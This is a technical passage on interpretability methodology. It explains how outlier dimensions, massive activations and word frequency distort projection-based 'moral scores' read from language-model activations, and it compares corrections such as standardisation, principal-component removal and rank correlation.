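Subtracting the mean centers a cloud of activations at the origin but doesn't change its shape. In many models that shape is very uneven. A few of the hundreds or thousands of coordinates have values so large, or so variable, that they can determine a score on their own. Researchers have described two kinds of extreme value, which distort a moral score in different ways and need different treatment.

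### Extreme coordinates and extreme tokens

An outlier dimension is a coordinate whose values are far larger or more variable than the rest on most inputs. A massive activation is an extreme value that appears only at certain tokens, such as the first. (Here "activation" means a single entry of the vector, not the whole vector.) *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) counts a value as massive if its magnitude is above 100 and at least around 1,000 times the median. In Llama 2 7B, the largest recorded value was about 2,600, and the median was 0.2. The massive values were in only two coordinates, and only at the first token and the first full stop or line break. In Llama 2 13B they appeared only at the first token, and in Mixtral 8x7B also at words such as "and" and "of".

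The same study checked whether massive activations occur in outlier dimensions. It identified outlier dimensions by an older definition, which requires magnitudes above 6 at more than 6% of tokens and a quarter of layers in nearly every text. The 7B model had 10 such dimensions and the 13B model had 25, and none of them held a massive activation.

Other studies define outlier dimensions differently. *Outlier Dimensions Encode Task-Specific Knowledge* (Rudman, Chen and Eickhoff, 2023) requires a variance at least five times the average. *Rethinking the Outlier Distribution in Large Language Models* (Raman, Sharma and Zhang, 2025) looks for coordinates with a very high mean and little variation around it. Mean-centring corrects for these high-mean coordinates because they add nearly the same amount to every projection score, but it can't correct for high-variance coordinates, which add a different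 amount for each text. Raman and colleagues also found that many of their outliers arise from the learned scale in layer normalisation, so a researcher who reads activations just after that step may find outliers that aren't in the residual stream.

Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, traced how massive activations form in Llama 2, Llama 3, Qwen2.5 and Qwen3. One or two early blocks add the extreme values to the residual stream, which carries them through the middle layers. Near the end, a few blocks add values of the opposite sign and cancel them. In Llama 2 7B, the early feed-forward block computes roughly

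$$\lambda\,(s^\top \tilde h)^2$$

in each affected coordinate, where $\tilde h$ is the normalised activation, $s$ is a fixed direction and $\lambda$ is a very large number. Most tokens have almost no component along $s$. The first token has a large one because it can attend only to itself, so the attention block applies the same linear map to it in every prompt, and that map turns it towards $s$. The word itself hardly matters. In Qwen3 8B, 99.93% of the vocabulary produced massive activations when placed first. Raman and colleagues give an idea of the scale of the cancellation: in Qwen2.5-7B, one coordinate of the first token averaged −9,057 in an early layer, and a late layer produced +9,178 at the same place.

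How much massive activations affect a moral score depends mainly on which tokens the score includes. Sun, Chen and colleagues report that the largest activation in Llama 2 7B averages 2,557. Suppose the first token of a sentence has this value in one coordinate, and a researcher averages over all the tokens. The first token then adds about 128 to the coordinate's average in a 20-token sentence and about 256 in a 10-token sentence. If the moral direction gives the coordinate a weight of only 0.01, the shorter sentence scores 1.28 higher, whatever the two sentences are about. Leaving the first token out of the average avoids this, although a full stop can cause the same problem.

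Reading only the last token is also risky, because in a text of one sentence that token may be the first full stop, which carries massive activations in this model. Sun, Canziani and colleagues found that, after the early blocks, the activations of all such tokens have pairwise cosines close to 1, so a cosine score taken there would be nearly the same for any text. The remaining coordinates may still hold information about the sentence, but a projection can pick it up only if the direction gives almost no weight to the massive coordinates. The massive values also vary too much to be treated as constants. The one that averages 2,557 has a standard deviation of 141, which is about 700 times the median magnitude.

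### What one coordinate contributes to a cosine

Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *All Bark and No Bite*, measured how much a few coordinates dominate cosine similarity in four older models: GPT-2, BERT, RoBERTa and XLNet. They call these coordinates rogue dimensions. Their method rests on the fact that a cosine is a sum with one term per coordinate:

$$\cos(x, y) = \sum_{i=1}^{d} \frac{x_i\,y_i}{\lVert x\rVert\,\lVert y\rVert}$$

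The contribution of coordinate $i$ to the expected cosine is the average of term $i$ over random pairs of tokens, and these contributions add up to the anisotropy $\bar c$. Each of the four models has 768 coordinates, so if all contributed equally, each would account for about 0.13% of $\bar c$.

They ran the models on 85,000 tokens from random Wikipedia articles, in stretches of 128 tokens, and drew 500,000 pairs. For comparison, they included Word2Vec and GloVe, older methods that give each word one fixed vector of 300 coordinates. The table shows some of the late layers. For its last column, they removed the top coordinate, recomputed all the cosines and correlated them with the originals.

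| Model and layer | Expected cosine | Share from the top coordinate | $r^2$ with the original cosines after removing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| XLNet, layer 11 | 0.981 | 99.6% | 0.124 |
| XLNet, layer 12 | 0.884 | 97.3% | 0.028 |
| BERT, layer 11 | 0.506 | 88.4% | 0.046 |
| GPT-2, layer 12 | 0.885 | 76.3% | 0.819 |
| RoBERTa, layer 12 | 0.745 | 66.3% | 0.566 |
| GloVe | 0.104 | 10.5% | 0.987 |
| Word2Vec | 0.130 | 3.1% | 0.998 |

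In XLNet's last layer, the top coordinate averaged 180, while the other 767 averaged about −0.08 with a standard deviation of 0.77. At a typical token, the top coordinate adds about 32,400 to the activation vector's squared length, and the others together add less than 500.

The $r^2$ in the last column shows whether the top coordinate affects the ranking of pairs by similarity or mostly just raises all the cosines. If that coordinate were exactly 180 at every token, it would raise all the cosines but change the ranking little, and $r^2$ would stay high. An $r^2$ of 0.028 means that the cosines over the other 767 coordinates account for under 3% of the variance in the original ones, so the ranking in XLNet's last layer depends almost entirely on one coordinate. In GPT-2, $r^2$ was still 0.819 without the top coordinate but fell to 0.232 without the top three. The 0.232 is less certain than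 the figures in the table, because the published values for removing three and five coordinates are identical to three decimals in every transformer layer, which looks like an error in one of the columns.

These results also suggest that anisotropy in these models is less general than it looks, because the long mean vector lies almost entirely along a few axes. With five coordinates removed, the expected cosine was at most 0.25 in every layer of every model.

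Timkey and van Schijndel next tested whether the coordinates that dominate cosine also affect the model's predictions. They set one coordinate at a time to zero in each of the last four layers and measured the change in predicted word probabilities with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ. In the last layers of GPT-2 and XLNet, removing the dominant coordinates changed the predictions very little. The mismatch between a coordinate's effect on cosine and its effect on predictions was milder in BERT.

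The values of the dominant coordinates separated full stops from other tokens and the first position from later ones. In layers 2 to 11 of GPT-2 and RoBERTa, pairs of first-position tokens had an average cosine similarity above 0.99, while pairs of tokens elsewhere averaged 0.623 in GPT-2 and 0.564 in RoBERTa. The paper came out before researchers distinguished massive activations from outlier dimensions, and its rogue dimensions probably include both. The extreme values at GPT-2's first token fit the later description of massive activations, but they can't account for the average of 0.623, which excludes first-position tokens.

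The link between outlier dimensions and punctuation is the biggest concern for moral scores. Suppose the condemned acts in a dataset come from forum posts that end in full stops, and the praised acts come from headlines that don't. A last-token score could separate the two groups well using only a coordinate that responds to full stops. Adding full stops to the headlines would then make the score fail.

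### Standardising the coordinates

A small example shows how an outlier dimension can reverse a moral ranking. Suppose activations have two coordinates. The first carries moral content, and the second is an outlier that depends on something irrelevant, such as punctuation. The direction is $v = (0.995, 0.1)$, which points almost entirely along the moral coordinate. A kind sentence has the activation $(1, 10)$ and a cruel one $(-1, 40)$, so their projection scores are

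$$0.995 \times 1 + 0.1 \times 10 = 1.995, \qquad 0.995 \times (-1) + 0.1 \times 40 = 3.005$$

The cruel sentence scores higher. Now suppose a large reference corpus has mean $(0, 25)$ and standard deviations of 1 and 15. Mean-centring turns the activations into $(1, -15)$ and $(-1, 15)$, which doesn't change the order. Standardisation also divides each coordinate by its standard deviation:

$$z_i = \frac{h_i - \mu_i}{\sigma_i}$$

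The activations become $(1, -1)$ and $(-1, 1)$, and the kind sentence comes out ahead.

| Treatment | Kind sentence | Cruel sentence |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.995 | 3.005 |
| Mean-centring | −0.505 | 0.505 |
| Standardisation | 0.895 | −0.895 |

A researcher can check for this problem before correcting it by calculating how much each coordinate contributes to the variance of the scores. A projection score is a sum of terms $v_i h_i$, so if the coordinates are uncorrelated, each contributes $v_i^2\sigma_i^2$. Here the contributions are 0.99 for the ordinary coordinate and 2.25 for the outlier. The outlier therefore accounts for 69% of the variance, which would not be apparent from $v$ alone because the outlier's weight is only about a tenth of the other coordinate's.

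The example reuses the original direction on the standardised activations to keep the arithmetic short. In a real study that would be a mistake, because a direction's weights depend on the units of the coordinates, and standardising changes those units. One unit along the second coordinate now equals 15 original units.

The mistake is most serious for a difference in means. Suppose kind sentences average 1 on the moral coordinate and cruel ones −1, and both groups have the same true average on the outlier. With 20 sentences in each group, chance alone will typically separate their outlier averages by about $15\sqrt{2/20} \approx 4.7$. The raw difference in means could then be $(2, 4.7)$, or $(0.39, 0.92)$ after scaling to length one, which is mostly noise from the outlier. Applied to the standardised activations, this direction gives the kind sentence −0.53 and the cruel one 0.53, so the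 order is wrong again. If the researcher standardises before subtracting the group averages, the difference is $(2, 0.32)$, the direction is $(0.99, 0.16)$, and the scores are 0.83 and −0.83.

Applying a linear probe trained on raw activations to standardised ones causes the opposite error. Training has usually already given highly variable coordinates small weights, and standardising shrinks their influence again. Retraining the probe on standardised activations or multiplying each old weight by $\sigma_i$ corrects this. A difference in means computed after standardising gives each coordinate the weight $(\mu_{A,i} - \mu_{B,i})/\sigma_i^2$ in the original units. This is the ideal probe's formula, $\Sigma^{-1}(\mu_A - \mu_B)$, with correlations between coordinates set to zero and $\Sigma$ estimated from the reference corpus.

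### Human similarity judgments and the late layers

Timkey and van Schijndel tested standardisation against people's judgments of meaning. They took 4,577 word pairs from four datasets in which people had rated how similar or related the words were. For each word, they averaged the model's activations over 200 to 500 sentences containing it, then correlated the similarity between the averages in each pair with the ratings. Standardising improved the correlation in nearly every layer of every model, but not in the early layers of BERT. Subtracting only the mean also helped in most layers, but not in the last layers of GPT-2 and XLNet, where one to three coordinates still had very large variance.

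After standardisation, cosines from the late layers matched human ratings about as well as those from the middle layers, and sometimes better. Earlier studies had found poor agreement in the last layers, and many researchers concluded that these layers discard meaning and specialise in prediction. The late layers still contained information about word meaning, but a few coordinates had dominated the cosines and obscured it.

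A researcher who finds that moral scores fade in the last third of a model should therefore standardise each layer separately before concluding that the moral content is gone. The experiment gives only limited support for this, because it studied single words and averaged their activations over hundreds of sentences. Averaging cancels most of what an activation holds about its particular context, including preparation for the next token. A score for one sentence is computed without that averaging, so the context-specific information remains.

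### Removing components and comparing ranks

Standardisation rescales each coordinate separately, so it fails to correct excess variation that runs diagonally across several. Suppose two coordinates rise and fall together, with a standard deviation of 15 along the diagonal and 1 across it. Each coordinate then has a standard deviation of about 10.6. Dividing both by 10.6 shrinks the cloud of points but leaves it 15 times longer than it is wide.

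Removing principal components works in any direction. Mu and Viswanath (2017), in *All-but-the-Top*, subtract the mean and then delete the part of each vector that lies along the top $D$ components $u_1, \dots, u_D$:

$$h' = (h - \mu) - \sum_{k=1}^{D} \big(u_k^\top (h - \mu)\big)\,u_k$$

"All-but-the-Top" suggests removing the top $D$ principal components from $d$-dimensional vectors, with $D$ close to $d/100$. Removing two or three from 300-dimensional word vectors improved their agreement with human similarity ratings on 13 of 14 comparisons. The same rule would remove about 41 components from a language model's 4,096-dimensional activations, and any of those might carry moral content.

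In the two-coordinate example, if the coordinates are uncorrelated across the reference corpus, the top component is the outlier axis. Deleting it gives scores of 0.995 and −0.995, slightly better than standardisation, because the example assumes the outlier is pure noise. If the outlier held some moral information, deletion would lose all of it, while standardisation would keep it at a reduced size.

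Timkey and van Schijndel also tried this method, removing seven components. It helped in most layers but did poorly in the last layers of RoBERTa and GPT-2. In RoBERTa, removing one component worked better than removing seven, and in the last layer of GPT-2 no number of components helped much. This sensitivity to $D$, the number of components removed, is a practical drawback because a researcher who tries several values and keeps the one with the best-looking moral scores has chosen the correction to suit the result.

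Rank correlation needs neither a reference corpus nor a choice of $D$. To compare two activations, it replaces each entry with its rank within its own vector, then correlates the two lists of ranks. In XLNet's last layer, a value of 180 gets only the top rank of 768, as it would if it were 18. In Timkey and van Schijndel's tests, rank correlation improved agreement with the ratings in every layer of every model, though often by less than standardisation did. An outlier still takes the top or bottom rank in nearly every vector, so it contributes a little to every similarity.

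In the broadest test, which is more recent, Parupudi removed components and also compared cosine with 18 other measures on the same 19 encoders. In the nine encoders where one coordinate held more than 1% of the variance, the rank measure's correlation with human labels was 0.053 higher than cosine's on average. Measures based on absolute rather than squared differences also did well. In the other ten encoders, even the best alternative gained only 0.001 over cosine. Across all 19, the share of variance in the largest coordinate predicted the gain, with a rank correlation of 0.86. In GPT-2, the extreme case, one coordinate held 41% of the variance, and the best alternative gained 0.148.

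Whether a model benefited from measures other than cosine depended more on its geometry than on how it was trained. E5-Mistral was trained specifically for cosine comparisons, but its variance was still concentrated in a few dimensions and other measures helped, while multilingual BERT, an ordinary language model, had well-spread variance and did not benefit from them. Most moral probes use ordinary language models, and most of the ones tested here, such as Qwen2.5-7B, had concentrated variance.

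In the concentrated encoders, removing the top ten components improved on plain cosine more than switching to ranks did. The study did not test standardisation, so the only direct comparison of all three remedies is the 2021 study of four small models, where standardisation did best overall.

Both studies compared one text with another, so their results apply only partly to moral scores. Rank correlation is suitable for judging whether two texts are alike, but a projection score is a weighted sum of coordinates, and ranks discard the distances on which that sum depends. Standardising the coordinates and then re-estimating the direction is a more natural choice for projection scores. Repeating the analysis with a few top components removed is also sensible, with their number fixed in advance.

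### Whether these coordinates serve a function

Some extreme values are essential to the model, although all of these remedies treat them as a nuisance. Sun, Chen and colleagues set four massive activations in Llama 2 7B to zero at the layer where they first appear, then let the rest of the model run. Its perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, rose from 5.47 to infinity, and its average accuracy on five question-answering tasks fell from 69% to 37%. Setting the same number of ordinary values to zero did no harm. Replacing the massive values with their averages over other texts did no harm either, so the model needs them to be large but not to vary with the input.

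Massive activations appear to play a role in attention. Each token's attention weights must add up to one, even when nothing earlier in the text is relevant, and many attention heads give most of their weight to the first token. Researchers call such tokens attention sinks. Massive activations make the sink tokens nearly identical after normalisation, so attending to them adds an almost constant vector. When Sun, Chen and colleagues gave small GPT-2 models explicit constants for this purpose, the models performed equally well and developed no massive activations.

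Sun, Canziani and colleagues argue that the size of these values is a by-product of standard design choices. They trained versions of a 7-billion-parameter model from scratch on 100 billion tokens. In the standard version, the largest value reached 3,818 and perplexity was 10.1. Adding a second normalisation after each block cut the largest value to 520, with a perplexity of 9.8, but attention sinks remained about as common. Replacing normalisation with a function that acts on each coordinate separately cut the largest value to 153, with a perplexity of 10.0. Scaling the attention outputs with a gate that depends on the current activation cut it to about 200 and nearly eliminated the sinks, again without noticeably hurting performance.

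Vemula (2026), in *Massive Activations Are Architecturally Robust*, tested a different version of the artifact hypothesis, that massive activations may arise because the residual stream has to serve both as a workspace and as the source of the model's predictions. Vemula split the residual stream in two. Each layer could write to and erase from a scratch stream but could only add to a protected stream, and by the end of training the model computed its predictions from the protected stream alone. If the double role caused massive activations, the protected stream should have had none.

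In a model with 290 million parameters, the protected stream still developed an outlier in a fixed coordinate, although the design was meant to make this structure unnecessary. The outlier's average magnitude was 7 times that of the median coordinate, compared with 28 times in a standard model, but it was 3.4 times as large at the first token as on average. With a stronger penalty on adding to the protected stream, the same coordinate was the top outlier in 96% of layers, up from 58%, and the first-token ratio rose to 4.7. A model with 160 million parameters gave similar results. Because the structure came back despite the design, Vemula concludes that it serves a function.

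The experiment is a good test of the double-role idea but weaker evidence of function. The protected stream receives its content from the scratch stream through a map that starts as a plain copy, and the outlier appeared in the same coordinate in both, so the model may have copied it across without needing it there. In the standard model of the same size, the outlier was about as large at the first token as elsewhere (a ratio of 1.01), which by the usual definitions makes it an outlier dimension and not a massive activation. Another comparison model that normalised its attention queries and keys had much smaller outliers and reached about the same perplexity. Vemula trained each version only once, and all the models were small.

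The experiments suggest that models benefit from having some constant for attention to fall back on, and that very large values are one way to provide it, though not the only one. People designing new models could therefore use an alternative, but a model already trained with massive activations depends on them.

Outlier dimensions can carry more specific information. Rudman and colleagues trained eight small models further on five classification tasks, then tried to do each task with just the coordinate of highest variance and a threshold. In GPT-2, this one coordinate told positive from negative film reviews with 91.69% accuracy, against 91.77% for the full model. A single coordinate did much worse in BERT (77.58% against 91.86%) and RoBERTa (63.85% against 94.35%). The further training may have put the information there, so the result doesn't show that the original GPT-2 held sentiment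 in that coordinate. But companies also train chat models further, partly on what to approve and refuse, and that training could use an outlier dimension in the same way. *Not a nuisance but a useful heuristic* (2025) found that some outlier dimensions in the last layer make the model more likely to predict frequent words.

Researchers can still leave a coordinate out of a measurement. Deleting an entry from a copied activation before computing a score doesn't change the model's behaviour, and it makes the score less informative only if the entry held information about the text's moral content. A coordinate can be essential to the model yet reveal little about a particular text. Massive activations are almost the same for every input, so dropping them from the score loses almost no information, even though setting them to zero inside the model would severely damage its performance.

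Changing the model while it runs requires more care. Suppose a researcher removes a moral direction from every activation to see whether verdicts change, and the direction has a weight of 0.1 on a coordinate that holds 2,557 at the first token. The removal subtracts a vector of length about 256 from that token's activation, whose median entry is 0.2. Any change in the verdicts might then come from a disturbed attention sink. To guard against this, the researcher can leave the first token untouched or set the direction's weight on massive coordinates to zero before removing the direction.

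Outlier dimensions vary from text to text, so they may be informative. Standardising them is safer than deleting them because it reduces their influence without erasing them. A researcher can test a coordinate more directly by training the probe with and without it, on texts matched for length and punctuation, and comparing accuracy on new texts. If accuracy falls without the coordinate, it held moral content or something correlated with moral content in those texts.

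## Word frequency in the inputs and in the predicted tokens

Moral words range from common ones like "help" and "kill" to rare ones like "magnanimous" and "embezzle". Activations partly reflect word frequency, so a score meant to track moral content can also track frequency. The frequency of the words in the text can distort the score, and so can the frequency of the word the model is about to predict, which may not appear in the text. These two effects need different corrections.

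### Common and rare words in the text

Zhou, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2022), in *Problems with Cosine as a Measure of Embedding Similarity*, compared BERT's cosines with expert judgments on about 5,400 pairs of sentences that share a word, such as "avoid" in "I try to avoid the company of gamblers" and "We avoided the ball". Experts had labelled each pair as using the word in the same sense or in different senses. The researchers computed the cosine between the word's two activations and counted a cosine above 0.8 as the same sense. In the tenth of the pairs with the most common words, the experts had labelled 54% as the same sense, but only 25% had a cosine above 0.8.

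Common words tend to have more senses, but the effect remained when the researchers controlled for the number of senses, the part of speech and the form of the word. It also appeared in a second dataset, where people had rated the similarity of two words in context on a ten-point scale. The effect there was modest, with frequency alone explaining 12% of the variance in cosine between two uses of the same word and 6% between different words.

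The likely cause is that a common word's activations are more spread out. The researchers took ten activations for each of 39,621 words and found the smallest ball containing all ten. The ball's radius correlated with log frequency at 0.62. A ball of radius $r$ centred at distance $c$ from the origin covers an angle of $2\arcsin(r/c)$ as seen from the origin. If $c$ is 2, increasing $r$ from 1 to 1.5 widens the angle from 60° to 97°, so fewer of the word's activations lie close in angle to a given vector at the ball's edge. The argument covers only two dimensions, and it doesn't explain why a common word's activations are less similar to one another.

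The earlier preprint *Frequency-based Distortions in Contextualized Word Embeddings* (Zhou, Ethayarajh and Jurafsky, 2021) gives examples of cosine both overestimating and underestimating how similar two words are. The activations for "alcohol" and "chemistry" were tightly grouped, and the cosine implied a similarity of 5.8 out of 10, while people rated it 3.6. The activations for "eliminate" and "out" were widely scattered, and the cosine implied 0.76, while people rated it 4.4.

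*Investigating the Frequency Distortion of Word Embeddings* (Valentini, Sosa and colleagues, 2022) found a different pattern in static embeddings, the older kind with one fixed vector per word. Pairs of common words had the highest average cosine similarity in all three kinds trained on English Wikipedia, which were skip-gram (a form of Word2Vec), GloVe and FastText.

To test whether cosine similarity depends on frequency only because common words are closer in meaning, the researchers shuffled all the words of Wikipedia into a random order and retrained the embeddings. Shuffling kept each word's frequency but made its neighbours arbitrary, so no two words should have been more alike than any others. The cosines still depended on frequency under all 78 combinations of training settings they tried. In the skip-gram vectors, the two largest principal components mostly followed frequency.

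They then tested how much word frequency could change a measured bias. Their gender score is a word's cosine with "she" minus its cosine with "he", so a positive score means a female association. "He" occurs about 12 million times in Wikipedia and "she" about 3.5 million. The researchers deleted random sentences containing "he" until about 10,000 uses remained, retraining the embeddings at several points. Because the deletions were random, "he" still appeared in the same kinds of context. But in GloVe, once "he" was rare enough, "war" and "battle" scored as more female than "hostess". In FastText, words in every frequency range scored as female. Changing the frequency of "european" or "poor" shifted scores for ethnicity and wealth similarly.

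A companion study, *The Undesirable Dependence on Frequency of Gender Bias Metrics* (Valentini, Fernandez Slezak and colleagues, 2023), compared embedding-based measures of gender bias with a simpler measure based on how often a word occurs near female and near male words. In shuffled text, the simpler measure showed no clear dependence on frequency, so the dependence seen in the embedding-based measures comes from the embeddings and not from the corpus.

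Higher word frequency lowered cosines in BERT but raised them in static embeddings, so a researcher can't assume which way frequency will distort a current model's scores. Repeating the shuffling test on such a model would require retraining it from scratch.

### How a moral direction inherits the effect

Suppose that log frequency moves activations along a direction $g$, much as moral content moves them along $u$. Leaving everything else out, the activation for word $i$ is

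$$h_i = \mu + a_i\,u + f_i\,g$$

where $a_i$ is its moral position and $f_i$ its log frequency, both relative to the average. The difference in means between a list $A$ of praised acts and a list $B$ of condemned ones is then

$$v_{\text{raw}} = (\bar a_A - \bar a_B)\,u + (\bar f_A - \bar f_B)\,g$$

If the praised words are more common on average, the direction points partly towards common words.

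For example, let $u$ and $g$ be perpendicular and of length one, and let $f$ rise by 1 for every tenfold increase in frequency. The lists differ by 2 in moral position, and the praised words are typically ten times as common. The direction is then $(2, 1)$, or $(0.894, 0.447)$ after scaling to length one. Take a petty wrong whose name is 100 times as common as the average word, at $(-0.5, 2)$, and a small kindness whose name is 100 times rarer than average, at $(0.5, -2)$. Their scores, after mean-centring, are

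$$0.894 \times (-0.5) + 0.447 \times 2 = 0.447, \qquad 0.894 \times 0.5 + 0.447 \times (-2) = -0.447$$

The petty wrong scores higher. Testing the direction on more words chosen in the same way would not reveal the problem, because frequency would help separate those words too.

PCA carries a greater risk because it finds the direction of greatest variance. If the words on a list differ more in frequency than in moral position, the first component will mostly reflect frequency, as it did in the shuffled Wikipedia. The direction that Schramowski and colleagues found runs from "welcome" to "kill", so it clearly doesn't reflect frequency alone, though frequency could still contribute to it. They and Hämmerl and colleagues used question templates that keep the surrounding words the same but don't control for the verb's frequency.

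These studies measured single words in older models, so they do not show how large the effect is in current models. A sentence usually mixes common and rare words, which should reduce the differences between texts.

### Outlier dimensions and the next word

The model computes its prediction from the last token's final activation, so that activation must hold information about the next token. Macocco, Graichen and colleagues (2025), in *Not a nuisance but a useful heuristic: Outlier dimensions favor frequent tokens in language models*, traced part of this information to outlier dimensions in the last layer. They gave eight models 50,000 fragments of Wikipedia text, each 100 words long, and had them predict the next token. They counted a dimension as an outlier if its median size across the fragments was in the top 1% of all values in the layer.

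By this definition, each model had between 4 and 38 outlier dimensions out of several thousand. The researchers set these dimensions to zero, then tried the reverse and kept only these.

| Model | Outlier dimensions | Accuracy: full model | Accuracy: outliers zeroed | Accuracy: only outliers kept | Distinct tokens predicted: full model | Distinct tokens predicted: outliers zeroed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
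| Pythia-12B | 36 | 43.0% | 34.3% | 4.7% | 7,504 | 11,116 |
| Mistral-7B | 28 | 46.6% | 41.9% | 1.7% | 6,334 | 7,098 |
| Llama-3-8B | 12 | 49.2% | 41.8% | 1.2% | 8,034 | 12,030 |
| OLMo-2-13B | 24 | 52.1% | 41.0% | 7.4% | 8,317 | 13,320 |
| Qwen-14B | 38 | 49.9% | 32.2% | 1.3% | 8,171 | 11,233 |
| OPT-13B | 4 | 42.7% | 42.5% | 0.0% | 7,911 | 9,026 |
| Gemma-9B | 6 | 48.4% | 48.0% | 0.1% | 8,229 | 8,539 |
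| Stable-12B | 23 | 49.4% | 30.2% | 0.0% | 8,029 | 1,821 |

In Pythia-12B, zeroing 36 outlier dimensions out of 5,120 cut accuracy by almost nine percentage points and increased the number of distinct tokens the model predicted by about 50%. Zeroing the same number of random dimensions changed accuracy by no more than 0.1 points in any model. With only their outlier dimensions left, Pythia predicted "the" for 15,272 of the 50,000 fragments and OLMo predicted it for 21,532. The correct answer was "the" or "a" 7.5% of the time.

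The unembedding matrix explains how this works. The score for token $t$ is a dot product, so it splits into a part from the set $O$ of outlier dimensions and a part from the rest:

$$\text{score}_t = \sum_{i \in O} h_i\,w_{t,i} + \sum_{i \notin O} h_i\,w_{t,i}$$

In several of the outlier dimensions, a token's entry in the unembedding matrix correlates with its frequency. Multiplying these entries by the large activation values gives common tokens a higher score. When Pythia predicts a word such as "the", its 36 outlier dimensions contribute about as much to the score as the other 5,084 coordinates combined. When Pythia predicts "States", the outlier dimensions still add about 5 to the score for "the", but "States" scores higher because the other coordinates favour it by more.

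OPT-13B and Gemma-9B are exceptions. Their outlier values are extreme, but the contributions of these dimensions to a token's score add up to roughly zero, and zeroing these dimensions hardly affects accuracy. Zeroing the outlier dimensions in Stable-12B sharply reduced its accuracy, but the model then predicted fewer distinct tokens, so its outlier dimensions must do something other than favour common words.

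A constant preference for common words would barely distort a moral score, because mean-centring would remove it. *Transformer Language Models Handle Word Frequency in Prediction Head* (2023) describes such a preference, produced by a fixed vector that the model adds in its final normalisation. But the outlier dimensions are only roughly constant. Across the 50,000 fragments, many of them correlated with the frequency of the token the model predicted, and this variation remains after centring.

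### Why a last-layer score follows the next word

The dependence on the next word is not limited to outlier dimensions. Let $y$ be the last token's final activation after normalisation, and $w_k$ the unembedding row for token $k$. There are far more tokens than coordinates, so one can normally write any direction $v$ as a weighted sum of these rows, with weights $c_k$ that add up to zero:

$$v = \sum_k c_k\,w_k, \qquad \sum_k c_k = 0$$

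The dot product $w_k^\top y$ equals $\log p_k$ plus a constant that is the same for every token, where $p_k$ is the probability of token $k$ coming next. The constant cancels because the weights add up to zero, which leaves

$$v^\top y = \sum_k c_k \log p_k$$

Every last-layer projection score is therefore a weighted sum of the log-probabilities of possible next tokens, whichever texts the researcher used to build the direction. (If the researcher skips the normalisation in a model that uses RMSNorm, the score also depends on the activation's length.) Two texts with identical next-token predictions get the same score, even if one describes a rescue and the other a murder. More often, two texts that describe the same act get different scores because their next-token predictions differ. For example, "She returned the wallet" and "She returned the wallet to" can score differently because the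 second has to continue with a word such as "its" or "the".

Last-layer scores may still reflect moral content, since a moral difference between texts can change which tokens are likely to come next. But the scores mix such differences with differences in grammar, punctuation and word frequency.

Liu, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *The Direction of Ignorance*, make it possible to separate out the frequency part. They looked for a vector $d$ that the unembedding matrix turns into the log frequencies of the tokens:

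$$W_U\,d \approx \log p_{\text{corpus}} + \text{constant}$$

In 14 models from the Llama, Gemma 3, Qwen2.5 and Pythia families, one such vector explained 75% to 92% of the variance in log frequency. Since Gemma 3 has this vector, the previous-generation Gemma-9B may be an exception only because its frequency information is spread over many ordinary coordinates.

Any final activation then splits into a multiple of $d$ and a remainder perpendicular to it, and so does its score:

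$$y = \lambda\,d + y_{\text{context}}, \qquad v^\top y = \lambda\,(v^\top d) + v^\top y_{\text{context}}$$

The number $\lambda$ measures how much the model relies on word frequency, and it is smaller when the context narrows down the next word. In Llama-3.2-3B, it was lower for "In the Louvre, we can find the" than for "In this world, we can find the". When the researchers joined two unrelated articles, $\lambda$ rose sharply where the second began, then fell as the model processed more of it.

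Now suppose $v^\top d = -4$. A kind text stops where almost anything could follow ($\lambda = 0.6$), and a cruel one stops where the next word is nearly certain ($\lambda = 0.1$). If the remainders contribute 0.5 for the kind text and −0.5 for the cruel one, the kind text scores $-2.4 + 0.5 = -1.9$ and the cruel one scores $-0.4 - 0.5 = -0.9$. The cruel text wrongly scores higher only because of where the two texts stopped.

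Wu, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Your UnEmbedding Matrix is Secretly a Feature Lens for Text Embeddings*, found signs of this in vectors for whole texts. They multiplied the last-layer vector of a passage about interpretability by the unembedding matrix to see which tokens scored highest. In Llama and Mistral models, most of the top six were punctuation marks or words such as "the", "a" and "in", which don't indicate the passage's topic.

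These derivations hold only for the last layer. Macocco and colleagues also found that most last-layer outlier dimensions are not outliers in earlier layers, so a moral score from a middle layer should be less affected by this mechanism.

### Corrections for frequency

Several of the available corrections come from research on word similarity, gender bias, prediction or text search, and were not tested on moral directions in the original papers. Liga and colleagues tried one other correction, giving sentences the same ending, on moral sentences.

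The simplest way to correct for the frequency of words in the text is to choose word lists of equal frequency. Valentini and colleagues suggest this for gender bias, but they did not test it and warn that it is hard to balance many words at once. If the lists have the same average frequency, the term $(\bar f_A - \bar f_B)\,g$ disappears from the difference in means. PCA also responds to the spread of frequencies within the lists, so all the words would have to be about equally common. Even a direction from balanced lists can give common words higher or lower scores if $u$ and $g$ are not perpendicular.

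Another proposal is to discount a vector's length by the frequency of the word. Wannasuphoprasit, Zhou and Bollegala (2023), in *Solving Cosine Similarity Underestimation between High Frequency Words by L2 Norm Discounting*, replace the cosine with

$$\cos_\alpha(x, y) = \frac{x^\top y}{\lVert x\rVert\,\alpha_x\,\lVert y\rVert\,\alpha_y}, \qquad \alpha = 1 + m\,(b - \log \text{frequency})$$

where $m$ and $b$ are constants fitted to human judgments, separately for function words such as "the" and for other words. For an ordinary word whose log frequency is 10 above $b$, $\alpha$ is about 0.957, which raises the cosine between two of its uses by about 9%. In BERT, the discount roughly halved the rate at which cosines fell with frequency. The share of same-sense pairs that the cosine identified rose from 75% to 84%, while precision fell from 0.64 to 0.61.

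The discount is better understood as an empirical adjustment that raises the scores of common words. The researchers explain it by saying that common words have longer vectors and that the cosine divides by length, but a cosine depends only on the angle between vectors, so length alone can't lower it.

Discounting by frequency is also a poor fit for moral scores. Dividing a score by a positive number never changes its sign, so the petty wrong in the earlier example would still score above the small kindness. A sentence also has no single frequency to discount by. And the relation between length and frequency may not be linear in newer models. *Weight Tying Biases Token Embeddings Towards the Output Space* (2026) reports that, early in the training of OLMo-1B, the lengths of the unembedding rows rose with frequency up to about 10,000 occurrences and then fell. This finding is about unembedding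 rows, not activations, but it is a reason to check the relation before assuming it is linear.

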